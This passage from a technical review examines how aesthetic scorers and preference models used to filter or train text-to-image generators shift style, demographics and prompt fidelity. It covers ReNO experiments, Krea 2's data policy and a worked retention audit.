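| SD 3.5 Medium | 94% | 46% | 79% | 48% | 58% | 49% |
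| SD 3.5 Large | 91% | 62% | 72% | 47% | 57% | 55% |

In three of the five models, fine-tuning on the set chosen by estimators produced pictures about as attractive as Alchemist's. With 500 test prompts, chance alone would often give a figure anywhere from 46% to 54%. But those models followed prompts much less well than the Alchemist models and produced more visible defects. The Alchemist models followed prompts about as well as the original models did, so fine-tuning on the estimators' set probably made prompt following worse.

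Startsev and colleagues blame overly strict thresholds on the aesthetic and quality estimators, which they say introduced "significant content bias" into the dataset. They also say that the complexity estimator favoured excessively complicated images, and that existing estimators can't reliably separate average images from outstanding ones. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the estimators one at a time. They also set a stricter threshold for technical quality than for aesthetics, because the aesthetic estimator was less consistent on the best images.

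The LAION control suggests that a strict aesthetic cut-off doesn't have to damage prompt matching. Every image in it scored at least 6.5, yet models trained on it followed prompts at least as well as the Alchemist models did. The complexity estimator, or the combination of several strict thresholds, is therefore a more likely cause of the problem than aesthetic selection itself. The comparison isn't exact because the two sets came from different pools of images.

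Four of the five models scored higher on ImageReward after fine-tuning on the LAION images. The gain was large for the oldest model, from 0.02 to 0.32, but SD 3.5 Medium fell from 0.97 to 0.87. These figures compare fine-tuning with no fine-tuning, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the LAION images' high aesthetic scores. Measuring that would require a control trained on 3,350 random large images.

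Loosening Alchemist's own threshold made the results look worse. Annotators preferred the look of pictures from models trained on the 3,350-image version over pictures from models trained on a version with about 19,000 images in 60% to 75% of comparisons, depending on the model. The smaller set also had a clear advantage over a 7,000-image version for four of the models, but a negligible one for SD 3.5 Large. For the two oldest models, though, training on the larger sets produced pictures that matched the prompts slightly better.

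Very strict selection can help late in training, even though keeping only 5% of the data from the beginning gave Liang and colleagues their worst results. This fits the Qwen team's reasoning for leaving aesthetic filters until late. The evidence supports at most a low cut-off for pretraining, but it supports strict selection by a good method for fine-tuning. Existing aesthetic scorers did less well there than one designed for the task.

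### When the same taste selects and judges

Several of these studies rely on automatic measures that reward some of the same qualities as the filter, so their results are partly circular. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes the same problem in search systems, where a language model's judgements shape a system and then help to evaluate it.

As a rough calculation, suppose a developer keeps the 25% of images with the highest scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average score rises by 1.27 standard deviations. The LAION predictor's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with people's ratings of the PARA photographs. At that correlation, the average rating would rise by only about 0.79 standard deviations. If a generator copied the filtered set perfectly, its improvement would be about 1.6 times as large when measured by the same scorer as when rated by people.

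Using a different model as the judge may not solve the problem. The correlations from *VIF-Bench* are 0.60 for GPT-5's ratings and 0.44 for people's. At those values, the same filter would raise GPT-5's ratings by 0.76 standard deviations and people's by 0.56.

*Diff-Aid* (2026) trained an add-on for an image generator with and without lower-quality pictures from an old model in its training data. Filtering raised the HPSv3 score from 10.74 to 10.84 and the aesthetic score from 6.73 to 6.76. The filter kept images that annotators had confidently preferred, and HPSv3 was trained on preferences of the same kind. Such small gains on these measures are poor evidence that people would notice a difference.

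A benchmark can also introduce circularity. VBench measures aesthetic quality with the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. Liang and colleagues calculated FID against MJHQ-30K, a set of Midjourney pictures chosen partly by aesthetic score, so generators that produce similarly polished images have an advantage.

This bias should favour filtered models, which makes some of the negative results more convincing. The mixed video dataset ranked first on aesthetic quality even though the LAION predictor measured it. Liang and colleagues' strictest filter gave their larger model a poor FID despite the polished reference set. The bias also makes small gains from filtering less convincing, including the better FID of their smaller model.

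Human judges avoid the circularity, but their standards change. *Fine-T2I* (2026), a paper presenting a fine-tuning dataset, notes that people once preferred highly stylised generated pictures and now tend to prefer realistic ones. In one of its examples, the pictures with higher aesthetic scores look less natural than those with lower scores. A scorer trained on older ratings could therefore show an improvement that people would have agreed with a few years ago but would reject today.

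*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* suggests measuring circularity by comparing automatic rankings with human ones. For aesthetic filtering, researchers could have both the scorer and people rank the same filtered and unfiltered generators. If the filtered generators place higher only in the scorer's ranking, the apparent improvement reflects the criteria the scorer used to select the training data.

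## Which of the scorers' preferences reach generated images?

A scorer's preference has to pass through four links before it affects what people see:

1. The scorer gives higher scores to images with some feature, such as a blurred background.
2. The cut-off makes that feature more common in the training set.
3. The generator learns the new frequencies.
4. People who don't mention the feature in their prompts get it more often.

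Researchers have measured the first link for many features, and Taylor and colleagues measured the second for caption words and image sources. The third link has the least evidence. Nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing the people or styles in images from matched generators trained with and without an aesthetic filter, so claims that filtering changed who or what styles appear are inferences. Studies of finished generators cover the fourth link, but they don't separate the effect of filtering from other causes.

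### Overall frequencies and single prompts

The images a generator produces for a prompt depend mainly on training images with similar captions, so the earlier formula for a group's share after filtering applies to each caption separately.

Suppose 30% of the images captioned "a doctor" show women. If these images pass the scorer's cut-off at 1.2 times the rate of the others, women's share rises to 34%. If both groups pass at the same rate, the share stays at 30%, even if the cut-off makes captions containing the word "woman" twice as common overall.

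Taylor and colleagues counted captions that name a group. Their audit doesn't cover captions that leave gender out, which probably have more influence on the images people get by default. A surplus of captions about women could still have an effect, because generators carry some of what they learn from one caption over to others, but the size of that effect is unknown.

### Generators trained on filtered and unfiltered data

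Li, Zou and colleagues at Amazon (2024) ran the closest thing to a direct test in *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation*. They trained the same network, from Stable Diffusion 2, on a billion web images and on a filtered subset of 250 million. They then scored the training sets and the generated images with V2 of LAION's predictor.

| | Unfiltered | Filtered | Difference |
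|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the training images | 5.00 | 5.33 | 0.33 |
| Average score of the generated images | 5.07 | 5.20 | 0.13 |

About 40% of the difference between the datasets appeared in the generated images. One likely reason it wasn't more is that the prompt determines much of what an image shows, regardless of the training data. The model trained on filtered data also followed prompts about as well as the one trained on unfiltered data.

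The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the aesthetic filter, because Li and colleagues also removed unsafe, duplicate and small images. It also doesn't show which features caused the higher scores, except for meme text. The generator trained on unfiltered data produced more pictures with meme text, which was common in that data. The LAION predictor tends to give text-heavy images low scores, so the aesthetic filter may have removed many of the memes. HPSv2 and CLIP gave the pictures with meme text higher scores, so a developer relying on those two measures would have concluded that filtering made the generator worse.

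Evidence about how filtering affects the people in generated images comes from a content filter rather than an aesthetic scorer. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company removed violent and sexual images from the training data of its 2022 generator. According to a news report, The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects*, filtering cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the dataset by 14% and "man" by 6%. The generator trained on unfiltered data already tended to show men, and the one trained on filtered data showed almost only men.

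The ratio of "woman" to "man" fell by only about 9%, much less than the change in the pictures. Perhaps the filter removed more women from images with captions like the test prompts, or perhaps the generator exaggerated whichever gender was in the majority. OpenAI later loosened its filters for DALL·E 3, and its *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that this reduced the model's bias against generating women.

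OpenAI's experience is good evidence that filtering can change who appears in generated images. It can't show whether an aesthetic filter would make women more or less common in them, because a filter for sexual images removes women disproportionately, while the LAION predictor's strictest tier has a larger share of captions that mention women.

### What finished generators produce

*Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) had 60 social media users judge 1,200 generated images. Of these, 86.5% showed lighter skin tones, 74% showed younger people and 22% had sexualised content, although developers had trained the generators to avoid such content. The prompts included flattering, unflattering and neutral descriptions, so the figures don't only describe the generators' default output.

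An aesthetic filter could have contributed to these figures, but so could the unfiltered images. Most of the faces that Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found in LAION-5B were White, and young adults were overrepresented. A generator whose output matched the demographics of the unfiltered collection would show both patterns.

Comparing generators from different years doesn't solve the problem. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) compares faces from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Stability AI hasn't disclosed the newer model's training data, but its documentation mentions aesthetic ranking, filters for unsafe and near-duplicate images, and captions written by a vision-language model. The two generators also differ in size and architecture, and the older one learned from filtered data too, so a difference between their faces could have many causes.

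### Raising a score by changing the starting noise

There is much stronger evidence about what happens when a score becomes the target of optimisation. Abdel Magid and colleagues used a method called ReNO, short for reward-based noise optimisation. It works with generators that turn random noise into a picture in a single step:

1. The generator draws a picture from noise ε and prompt p.
2. The scorer rates the picture.
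3. Software calculates how a slight change to each number in the noise would affect the score, then moves the noise in the direction that raises it.
4. The process repeats, 100 times in these experiments.

As a formula, each step is

ε_new = ε + η ∇ [K(ε) + λ R(G(ε, p), p)]

G is the generator, whose parameters stay fixed, and R is the score. ∇ is the gradient, which gives the direction of steepest increase, and η sets the step size. K keeps the noise close to ordinary random noise, and λ sets how much the score counts.

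Any optimisation of this kind changes a picture somewhat, so the researchers used a score called Incompression as a baseline. It measures fine detail with the same mathematics as JPEG compression and involves no human judgements. The paper is inconsistent about whether raising this score adds fine detail or removes it.

### Sexualised pictures

In the first experiment, the prompts described a full-body photo of a person, often with a stated race and an everyday activity such as eating a pizza. A classifier sorted the pictures into four levels of sexual content, and the researchers counted those rated above "neutral".

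Optimising for PickScore increased the rate of sexualised pictures by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The paper writes these figures as percentages, but its formula subtracts the rate before optimisation from the rate after, so a rise from 5% to 24% would count as 19. The share of the body that was bare skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

PickScore had the largest effect overall. The LAION predictor showed a similar gap between women and men with one of the three generators, SD-Turbo. These rates include pictures that many people would consider mild, because the lowest level of sexual content counts the same as the highest.

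### Changes in apparent race and gender

The second experiment used prompts that named an occupation but no race or gender, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". The researchers first searched for starting noise that made the generator draw a particular kind of person, such as a Black woman, from the neutral prompt. They then raised each score and compared the person's apparent race and gender before and after. Of the 1,800 starting pictures, the classifier labelled 1,114 as White, 461 as Black, 147 as Asian and 78 as Latino.

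In this table, the last column is calculated from the published percentages. White people made up 62% of the starting pictures.

| Score raised | Black to White | Asian to White | White stayed White | White share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 86.1% | 93.2% | 99.1% | 95% |
| ImageReward | 80.5% | 83.7% | 96.7% | 90% |
| CLIP | 32.8% | 40.1% | 86.6% | 67% |
| PickScore | 8.0% | 30.6% | 78.4% | 54% |
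| LAION predictor | 5.7% | 15.6% | 63.6% | 44% |
| Incompression (baseline) | 10.4% | 15.0% | 90.3% | 61% |

HPS and ImageReward turned more than 80% of the Black people White. This agrees with how the two models ranked matched pictures of different people.

The LAION predictor had the opposite effect. Raising its score changed 17.6% of the White people to Asian and 13.8% to Black, while raising the baseline score changed 4.6% and 2.3%. Lowering the LAION score changed 31.2% of the Black people to White, compared with 7.8% for the baseline. In these generated pictures, a higher LAION score tended to go with people who didn't look White.

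A filter for web photographs might not have this effect. When Xu edited skin lightness, the LAION predictor also appeared to favour darker skin in synthetic pictures, but this preference almost disappeared in photographs of real people. ReNO uses only synthetic pictures, so the same preference could be affecting its results.

The classifier is another reason for caution because it uses CLIP ViT-L/14, the same model behind V2 of the LAION predictor. It assigns race by comparing a picture's CLIP embedding with the average embeddings of real portraits from the Chicago Face Database. Raising the LAION score changes the picture's embedding in that same space, so the label might change without a change that people would notice. Asking people to label a sample of the pictures would show whether this happens.

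The LAION score had a small effect on gender, consistent with a slight preference for women. Raising the score turned 6.4% of the men into women, compared with 3.1% for the baseline, and 8.3% of the women into men, compared with 8.8%. Lowering it turned 19.4% of the women into men, compared with 3.9%. ImageReward had the opposite effect, turning 38.6% of the women into men.

The results don't rank the scorers by how biased they are, because the researchers didn't push all the scores equally hard. They set the weight λ to 5 for HPS, 1 for ImageReward, 0.1 for the LAION predictor and 0.05 for PickScore. The scores use different scales, so the weights alone don't show which score they pushed hardest.

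### Why optimisation can exaggerate the effect of filtering

A simple model shows how the strength of selection matters. Suppose that training makes high-scoring pictures more common in proportion to e^(βs), where s is the score and β is the strength of the reward. Two equally common groups have bell-shaped scores with standard deviation σ, and their means differ by δ. The reward then raises the average score within each group by Δ = βσ² and multiplies the ratio of the two groups by e^(βδ), so

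change in the ratio = e^(δΔ/σ²)

For groups A and B in the earlier example, δ is 0.3 and σ is 0.5. If the average score rises by 0.33 points, as it did in Li and colleagues' filtered dataset, the ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 1.5. With the same scorer bias, a rise of 3 points increases the ratio by a factor of 37.

ReNO can go further, because it keeps changing each picture as long as the score rises. Even a tiny scoring advantage for one group could shift most pictures toward that group, provided the advantage is consistent and changing the noise can make the generator depict that group. A filter only chooses among existing pictures, so the ReNO percentages don't estimate how a score cut-off would change a dataset.

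### Training generators with a preference model

ReNO leaves the generator unchanged, but many developers train the generator to earn higher scores. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise HPSv2.1 scores and a small face generator to raise PickScore. In both cases, a separate model that predicts attractiveness rated the faces higher as training progressed. The faces also became younger and more female, and the face generator often turned non-White faces White.

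PickScore had only a small effect of this kind in Abdel Magid and colleagues' experiment. It changed 8% of the Black people in the images to White, but the set as a whole became less White. A preference model's demographic effect seems to depend on the generator, the prompts and the training method as well as on the model itself.

Optimisation could also override an explicit request. Mannering and colleagues asked the generator PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face", then used 20 steps of ReNO to raise the HPSv2.1 score. Predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. HPSv2.1 takes the prompt as input, so raising its score should have made the face fit the request better.

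Part of the problem may lie in the human judgements that preference models learn from. Mannering and colleagues showed 47 participants sets of four faces presented as AI-generated, although two in each set were real photographs. Participants tended to rank the real face they found more attractive above the other real face, even when asked only about image quality. However, they rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so the rankings could have influenced those ratings.

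To test whether the scorers shared this bias, the researchers edited 40 facial attributes in 100 celebrity photographs, which gave 16,000 pictures. Of these attributes, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the scores from PickScore (0.64), HPSv2.1 (0.68), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS, another preference model (0.49). It wasn't among the five strongest for the LAION aesthetic predictor, which doesn't seem to share the bias to the same degree.

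The LAION predictor learned from human ratings, so Mannering and colleagues' description of it as a control that didn't learn from human preferences is misleading. They see no clear pattern in its results, but this is debatable. Its strongest correlations included blond hair (0.37), earrings (0.34), arched eyebrows (0.32) and a moustache (−0.31). In celebrity photographs, women are more likely than men to have the first three and far less likely to have a moustache. This fits the other signs that the predictor slightly favours women, though the edits may have changed more than one attribute at a time.

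### Prompts that ask for unattractive pictures

A scorer's preference can also affect generated images by making other kinds of image harder to get. Guo and colleagues tested this with prompts for images that most people would consider bad. They took 300 captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and chose two to four of 12 qualities, such as lighting, colour and emotion, for each caption. A language model then rewrote each caption to ask for undesirable versions of those qualities.

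Each generator produced one image from the original caption and one from the rewritten caption. A vision-language model then judged which image better matched the rewritten caption, and its judgments agreed well with those of human judges. A generator failed if its image from the rewritten caption matched that caption no better than its image from the original caption did.

DanceFlux, a version of the generator Flux Dev with further training on HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores, failed about 64% of the time, significantly more often than Flux Dev. Playground, a version of SDXL meant to produce attractive pictures, also failed significantly more often than SDXL. But a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained to raise PickScore didn't fail significantly more often than the original.

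The table shows HPSv3's scores for how conventionally attractive the pictures were. HPSv3 was given the original caption in both cases. The scores for ordinary pictures are calculated from the published differences.

| Generator | Ordinary caption | Request for bad qualities |
|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| DanceFlux | 13.9 | 12.8 |
| Flux Krea | 12.1 | 7.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 11.7 | 6.5 |
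| The same, trained on PickScore | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 12.1 | 2.7 |

When asked for bad qualities, DanceFlux drew pictures that scored higher than Flux Dev's ordinary ones. Nano Banana's ordinary pictures scored about as well as Flux Dev's, but its score fell by 9.4 points when it was asked for bad qualities. This suggests that a generator can draw attractive pictures by default and still produce bad qualities on request.

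Guo and colleagues also gave preference models both pictures and the rewritten caption to see which picture scored higher. HPSv3 chose the wrong picture in 62% of pairs, HPSv2.1 in 44%, ImageReward in 24% and PickScore in 15%. HPSv3's wrong choice was usually the prettier picture. CLIP, which several of these preference models build on, was wrong in only 9% of pairs, so the preference models' extra training seems to have made them worse at this task.

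Similar errors occurred with emotions. The researchers edited happy faces to look angry, afraid or sad, then used a prompt that specified the negative emotion. HPSv3 scored the edited face higher than the happy original in 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness.

The same thing happened with photographs. The researchers selected 2,928 pictures from AVA with apparently deliberate flaws, such as motion blur or film grain. They compared each with a clean generated picture of the same subject, using a prompt that asked for the flaw. HPSv3 still scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale from roughly 0 to 15. Guo and colleagues assume that photographers who enter contests intend such flaws. Some entries may just be poor photographs, but a picture with the requested blur should still fit the prompt better than one without it.

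### Filtering or preference training?

Guo and colleagues argue that aesthetic bias comes from preference training, in which developers deliberately build in people's tastes, whereas demographic bias comes mostly from pretraining data. If they are right, aesthetic filters contribute much less to aesthetic bias than the four-link chain suggests.

Their comparisons support the first half of the claim. DanceFlux started as Flux Dev, so the two share pretraining data, and DanceFlux's extra failures must come from its later training. Models without that training also followed many requests for bad qualities, so any filtering of their training data had left enough unattractive pictures for them to learn to draw such images.

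But the experiment can't show that filtering has no effect, because both sides of each comparison used the same filtering. Guo and colleagues state the claim as background and don't test it. They also measure whether a generator can draw something unattractive on request, not what it draws by default. A filter could make the generator draw sunny landscapes much more often by default and still leave enough gloomy ones in the training data for it to learn to draw them on request.

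Demographic bias can also enter through a preference model, since HPS and ImageReward changed people's apparent race in generators whose pretraining data stayed the same. Filtering and preference training can both contribute to either kind of bias. The available experiments show larger effects from preference training, but nobody has compared the two in one generator.

### What causes the "AI look"?

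People often complain that generated pictures look glossy, with bright lighting, waxy skin and heavily blurred backgrounds. Krea partly blames aesthetic scorers, but at least three other causes are possible, and different parts of the look may have different causes.

Aesthetic filtering is a plausible cause of blurred backgrounds and bright lighting. The LAION predictor can detect both, though there is only weak evidence that it scores them higher. Filtering is a less plausible cause of waxy skin, which the predictor can barely detect. A mild filter would probably have only a small effect. In Li and colleagues' experiment, several filters together raised the average score of generated pictures by only 0.13 points. Strict selection of images for fine-tuning could have a larger effect.

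The evidence is stronger for **preference training**, which made pictures more polished in comparisons by Guo and colleagues and made faces younger and more conventionally attractive in those by Mannering and colleagues. It could also encourage soft textures, because PickScore scored blurred photographs higher than the originals in Xu's test.

Krea's generator, Flux Krea, supports this explanation. Krea trained a raw version of Flux on its own team's taste, partly to avoid the AI look. If it succeeded, later training was enough to remove the look or prevent it, without new pretraining data. This doesn't prove that preference training caused the look in other generators, because later training could also correct a fault that came from filtering.

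Preference training can't be the only cause of smooth skin. Mannering and colleagues point out overly smoothed skin in a face from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 generator that had no preference training of this kind, though this is a single picture and the prompt asked for an attractive face. Compression may be another cause, since most generators work on a compressed version of the picture, which Li and colleagues note may represent small faces badly.

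**Synthetic training data** could pass the look from one generator to the next. The MONET dataset, for example, includes images made by other generators. Aesthetic scoring could make this worse. The ERNIE team found that LAION's scorer tends to overrate AI-generated pictures, so keeping only images that score above a cut-off would increase their share of newly scraped data. This explanation fits recent generators better than those of 2022, whose training images mostly predate the spread of AI pictures on the web.

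**Sampling settings** affect the look without any change to the generator. The main one is guidance, which makes a picture follow its prompt more closely. At each step, the generator makes one prediction with the prompt, v(p), and one without it, v(0). It then uses

v = v(0) + w × (v(p) − v(0))

where w is the guidance scale. At w = 1, the generator simply uses its prediction for the prompt. Li and colleagues used 7.5, which multiplies the prompt's influence by 7.5. High values tend to increase contrast and colour saturation and to make pictures for the same prompt more alike, so guidance could turn a slight tendency in the training data into an obvious one.

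Guidance is the easiest cause to test, since anyone with an open generator can change the guidance scale, w, and compare the pictures. Separating the effects of filtering and preference training would require four versions of one generator (one with both, one with neither, and one with each alone), all sampled at the same guidance scale. Researchers could then measure brightness, background blur and skin texture separately, instead of asking only whether the pictures look artificial.

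## What can replace a single cut-off?

A single cut-off removes broken images, dull images and unpopular styles in one step, so a developer can't relax one of these exclusions without relaxing the others. The alternatives handle each one separately. The fullest public account of this approach covers Krea 2, a text-to-image generator from June 2026.

Lee and colleagues argue in the Krea 2 report that aesthetic and image-quality models introduce implicit biases into a dataset, which matters to them because they want the generator to cover many styles. In a conference talk, AI Engineer's *Training Krea 2* (2026), Sangwu Lee gave the example of low-resolution footage from an old CRT screen, which would get a poor quality score even though some people want that look.

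### What Krea 2 uses instead

Krea still uses aesthetic scores, but only to drop extremely poor images once training moves to higher resolutions. It doesn't train the generator on high-scoring images more often than others. Krea hasn't published its thresholds, but a low cut-off may barely change the balance between groups, as the example of groups A and B showed.

Krea trains small classifiers for specific defects. Its researchers write a prompt that gets a large vision-language model to recognise one defect, such as a border, and run the prompt on a set of images. They then use the model's answers to train a classifier small enough to run on billions of images. A developer can test and adjust a border detector on its own, which is impossible with a score that combines every kind of fault.

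But Krea uses 30 to 40 classifiers and other filters, and small errors add up. If 35 independent filters each wrongly removed 1% of the good photographs and 2% of the good drawings, 70% of the photographs would survive but only 49% of the drawings. Some of Krea's filters measure entropy and the share of black or white pixels, which could make them reject simple graphics. The MOSS-Image team's extra filter also had limits on entropy and brightness, and their generator became much worse at drawing text.

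Krea also tags images with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each image's embedding from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a horse, blur or a watermark, so the features active in an image can serve as its tags. A vision-language model names each feature from the images that activate it most. A developer can then remove images with watermarks or sample more images in a wanted style, if the dictionary has features for them.

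The same technique could help to find shortcuts in an aesthetic scorer. The autoencoder approximates an embedding as

e ≈ c + Σ aᵢdᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, aᵢ is how active it is in this image, and c is a constant. Substituting this into the linear formula s = w · e + b gives

s ≈ Σ aᵢ(w · dᵢ) + constant

So w · dᵢ is roughly the number of points that feature i adds per unit of activity. With an autoencoder trained on the right CLIP embeddings, a developer could list the named features that raise LAION scores most, then test whether those features raise people's ratings as much. Lee and colleagues don't report trying this.

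To keep rare subjects, Krea groups images with similar embeddings into clusters and samples across them. Suppose one cluster has a million sunsets and another has 2,000 pictures of bookbinding. Taking 2,000 images from each keeps all the bookbinding and removes 99.8% of the sunsets, without ranking either by beauty. ERNIE-Image also samples by category, but its category weights depend partly on aesthetic scores.

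A cluster can still hide rare subjects, such as one little-known actor among thousands of others. Krea therefore searched its captions for about 5 million concepts from English Wikipedia and gave priority to images of the rare ones. It then checked that the sampling hadn't dropped any concept entirely. This check is less effective at protecting subjects that English Wikipedia covers poorly.

Finally, Krea keeps some undesirable images if their captions describe them accurately. A generator that has learned what "overexposed phone snapshot" means can draw one on request and avoid the look at other times. One common way to avoid it is a negative prompt, which replaces the no-prompt prediction v(0) in the guidance formula with v(n), the prediction for a description of the unwanted look:

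v = v(n) + w × (v(p) − v(n))

When w is above 1, each step moves the picture away from that description. This works only if the training captions mention the fault. Krea's captioning model repeatedly described the subject of a painting but omitted the frame and the white wall behind it. A generator trained on such captions tends to show every painting on a white wall. Krea removed these training images or sampled them less, although an aesthetic scorer might have rated them highly.

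Krea hasn't shown how much its data policy helps. Lee and colleagues compare architectures, but not generators trained under different data policies. In the talk, Lee showed four varied burning skulls from Krea 2 beside four similar ones from an OpenAI model. Krea chose that example, and the variety could instead come from the language model that Krea trains to expand short prompts, which is rewarded for producing varied pictures. When the researchers made that reward too small, the pictures quickly became less varied.

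Krea has mostly moved aesthetic selection to the later stages of training. It fine-tunes the generator on a small, hand-picked set of highly aesthetic images, and it uses an aesthetic model to provide the main reward in reinforcement learning.

### Filters for one medium

A filter designed for one medium can also fail on another. Anime often holds one drawing for several frames, and animators stretch a character into a smear for a frame or two to suggest speed. *AniMatrix* (2026), a paper on an anime video generator from Tencent, says that filters tuned on live action mistake both techniques for defects.

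The team started with 150 million clips. General checks, some adjusted for anime, left 16 million. Five models built for anime cut these to 6 million, and professional reviewers approved 1 million. The reviewers judged whether a director could reasonably have chosen each movement, even if it was physically impossible.

Tencent still used aesthetic scoring. It removed the 30% of clips that an anime-adapted scorer rated lowest, and the lowest 30% for technical quality. Together the two rules would remove between 30% and 60% of clips, depending on their overlap. The general checks also rejected 89% of the clips before the five anime models ran, so those models couldn't restore any clips wrongly rejected earlier.

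The team then used sampling weights to restore some balance:

weight = (1 / (n_s × n_m × n_c × n_v))^0.7

The four counts are the numbers of clips that share this clip's style, motion, camera work and visual effects. Digital anime made after 2010 outnumbered older hand-painted styles by about eight to one. If the other three counts are equal, the weights reduce this ratio to 1.9 to one. The team also set minimum numbers of clips for combinations of style and content. For example, clips in the style of the director Makoto Shinkai were mostly scenic views, so without these minimums the generator might have learned that the style implies a landscape.

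Professional evaluators rated AniMatrix above two general video generators on four of five measures. But the team had also changed the captions, the way the generator receives instructions, and the later training. The paper's main experiments don't compare general filters with anime-specific ones. An easy test would be to run live-action filters on the clips that reviewers approved and count how many the filters reject.

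The alternatives differ more in cost than in the strength of their evidence:

| Method | Main cost | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Low aesthetic floor | One cheap score per image | Mild filtering slightly beat none in one experiment, which also changed other filters |
| Defect classifiers | Labels and a small model for each defect | Krea publishes no error rates |
| Sparse-autoencoder tags | One extra network, and names for its features | Krea calls the tags useful but gives no figures |
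| Cluster sampling | An embedding for every image, and human review of suspect clusters | Krea doesn't know how much its Wikipedia check helped |
| Detailed captions | A vision-language model run on every image | Krea reports faster learning with long captions |
| Filters for one medium | Specialist labels and reviewers | Reviewers agreed on over 90% of clips, but there is no training comparison |

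### Whose taste should count?

These methods tell a developer what an image contains, but someone still has to decide how much of each kind to keep.

Taylor and colleagues would use several measures that describe images without ranking them, such as how photorealistic an image is or which visual culture it belongs to, rather than build a better universal scorer. AVA offers a start, because Murray and colleagues used its contests to identify 14 photographic styles, including motion blur and long exposure. With such measures, developers could say openly which styles their generators favour. Taylor and colleagues expect companies to resist, since admitting that different generators suit different purposes makes it harder to advertise one as the best.

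Taylor and colleagues warn that including more of a community's work can harm that community. Independent artists made much of the work in LAION's strictest tier, and it may be helping to improve generators that compete with them for work. They also expect that training on more pictures of women could worsen the problem of sexual images made without women's consent, though they haven't tested this.

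However, describing images doesn't settle which ones to keep. A developer with 20 descriptive measures and room for a tenth of the pool needs a rule for combining the measures, and that rule will reflect somebody's taste. The warning about inclusion makes the choice harder, because keeping a large share of a group's images isn't necessarily good for that group. Asking artists for permission would help with the use of their work, but it wouldn't protect people who appear in other people's photographs.

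Guo and colleagues accept a default that suits most people, but they want an explicit request for a blurred, gloomy or ugly picture to override it. They argue that if a generator keeps beautifying such pictures, users will gradually adapt to its taste, which they call "reversed alignment". For training data, their position implies keeping enough well-captioned examples of unpopular looks.

This rule doesn't help with details the prompt leaves out. Most prompts don't specify the lighting, the background or the race of the people, so the default still determines much of what users see. Guo and colleagues address a different objection, that pleasing the majority is a practical choice. They argue that a model can serve minority tastes without making ordinary pictures worse, and cite Nano Banana and GPT-Image as examples. But both models are closed, so outsiders can't tell what tradeoffs this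 flexibility required.

Krea argued in 2025 for tuning a generator to one deliberately chosen taste. According to a summary in *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), the company believes mixing people's preferences leads to "bland compromises", such as symmetrical compositions and soft textures. It found that fewer than a million excellent images were enough for this tuning, a late stage of training.

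Whether a compromise pleases nobody depends on how narrow people's tastes are. Suppose one person's ideal colour saturation is 2 on a ten-point scale and another's is 8. If dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from the ideal, a compromise at 5 gives a total of 18, while choosing either ideal gives 36, so the compromise is better. But if each person likes only pictures within two points of their ideal, the compromise pleases neither of them, while choosing one ideal pleases one. Krea's argument depends on many people having tastes this narrow.

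Flux Krea, which the company tuned this way, did better than the other Flux models when Guo and colleagues requested bad qualities. So tuning a generator to a deliberate taste doesn't have to make it inflexible. But Flux Krea started from a rawer version of Flux than the others, which may explain the result.

Tuning to one taste also gives whoever chooses it a lot of influence, which is Taylor and colleagues' complaint about the LAION predictor. A single taste is easier to defend if users can choose between generators with different tastes, and if developers add it late in training, when it is easier to change.

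### A worked audit

A developer who still wants a cut-off can measure its effects before using it. The easiest test is to calculate retention rates. The developer draws a random sample from the unfiltered pool and labels each image's medium, style and subject, along with the apparent race, gender and age of any people. The developer then calculates the share of images in each group that pass at each candidate cut-off.

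The table shows an invented pool with 70% photographs, 15% paintings and 15% text-heavy images, such as posters. The scores of the three groups follow bell curves with means of 5.0, 5.2 and 4.5, respectively, each with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Cut-off | Photographs kept | Paintings kept | Text-heavy images kept | Text-heavy share of the kept set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 97.7% | 99.2% | 84.1% | 13.2% |
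| 4.5 | 84.1% | 91.9% | 50.0% | 9.4% |
| 5.0 | 50.0% | 65.5% | 15.9% | 5.0% |
| 5.5 | 15.9% | 27.4% | 2.3% | 2.2% |

If the developer decides that no medium may lose more than a fifth of its share, only the cut-off of 4.0 works. At 4.5, text-heavy images would lose more than a third of their share, so the developer would need a separate, lower cut-off for them.

The table should also cover combinations of labels, such as paintings by region, to separate the effect of culture from that of medium. Labels can also reflect assumptions. Taylor and colleagues note that the Metropolitan Museum's department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania descends from the colonial category of "primitive art". A single rate for that department would average over many unrelated traditions.

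Measuring a group's retention rate at a strict cut-off requires a very large sample. At LAION's 6.5 cut-off, a sample of a million images leaves about 260. A group that makes up 1% of the pool would have only two or three of them, which is too few.

The next test is to edit real photographs, as Xu did with skin lightness, to find out which properties change the score. Useful edits include blurring only the background, brightening the whole picture and replacing the background with plain white. People should also rate the original and edited versions, for comparison. The developer should count how many images each edit moves across the cut-off. In the invented pool, an edit that lowered every photograph's score by 0.1 would remove another 8% of the photographs at a cut-off of 5.0, but only 1.3% at 4.0.

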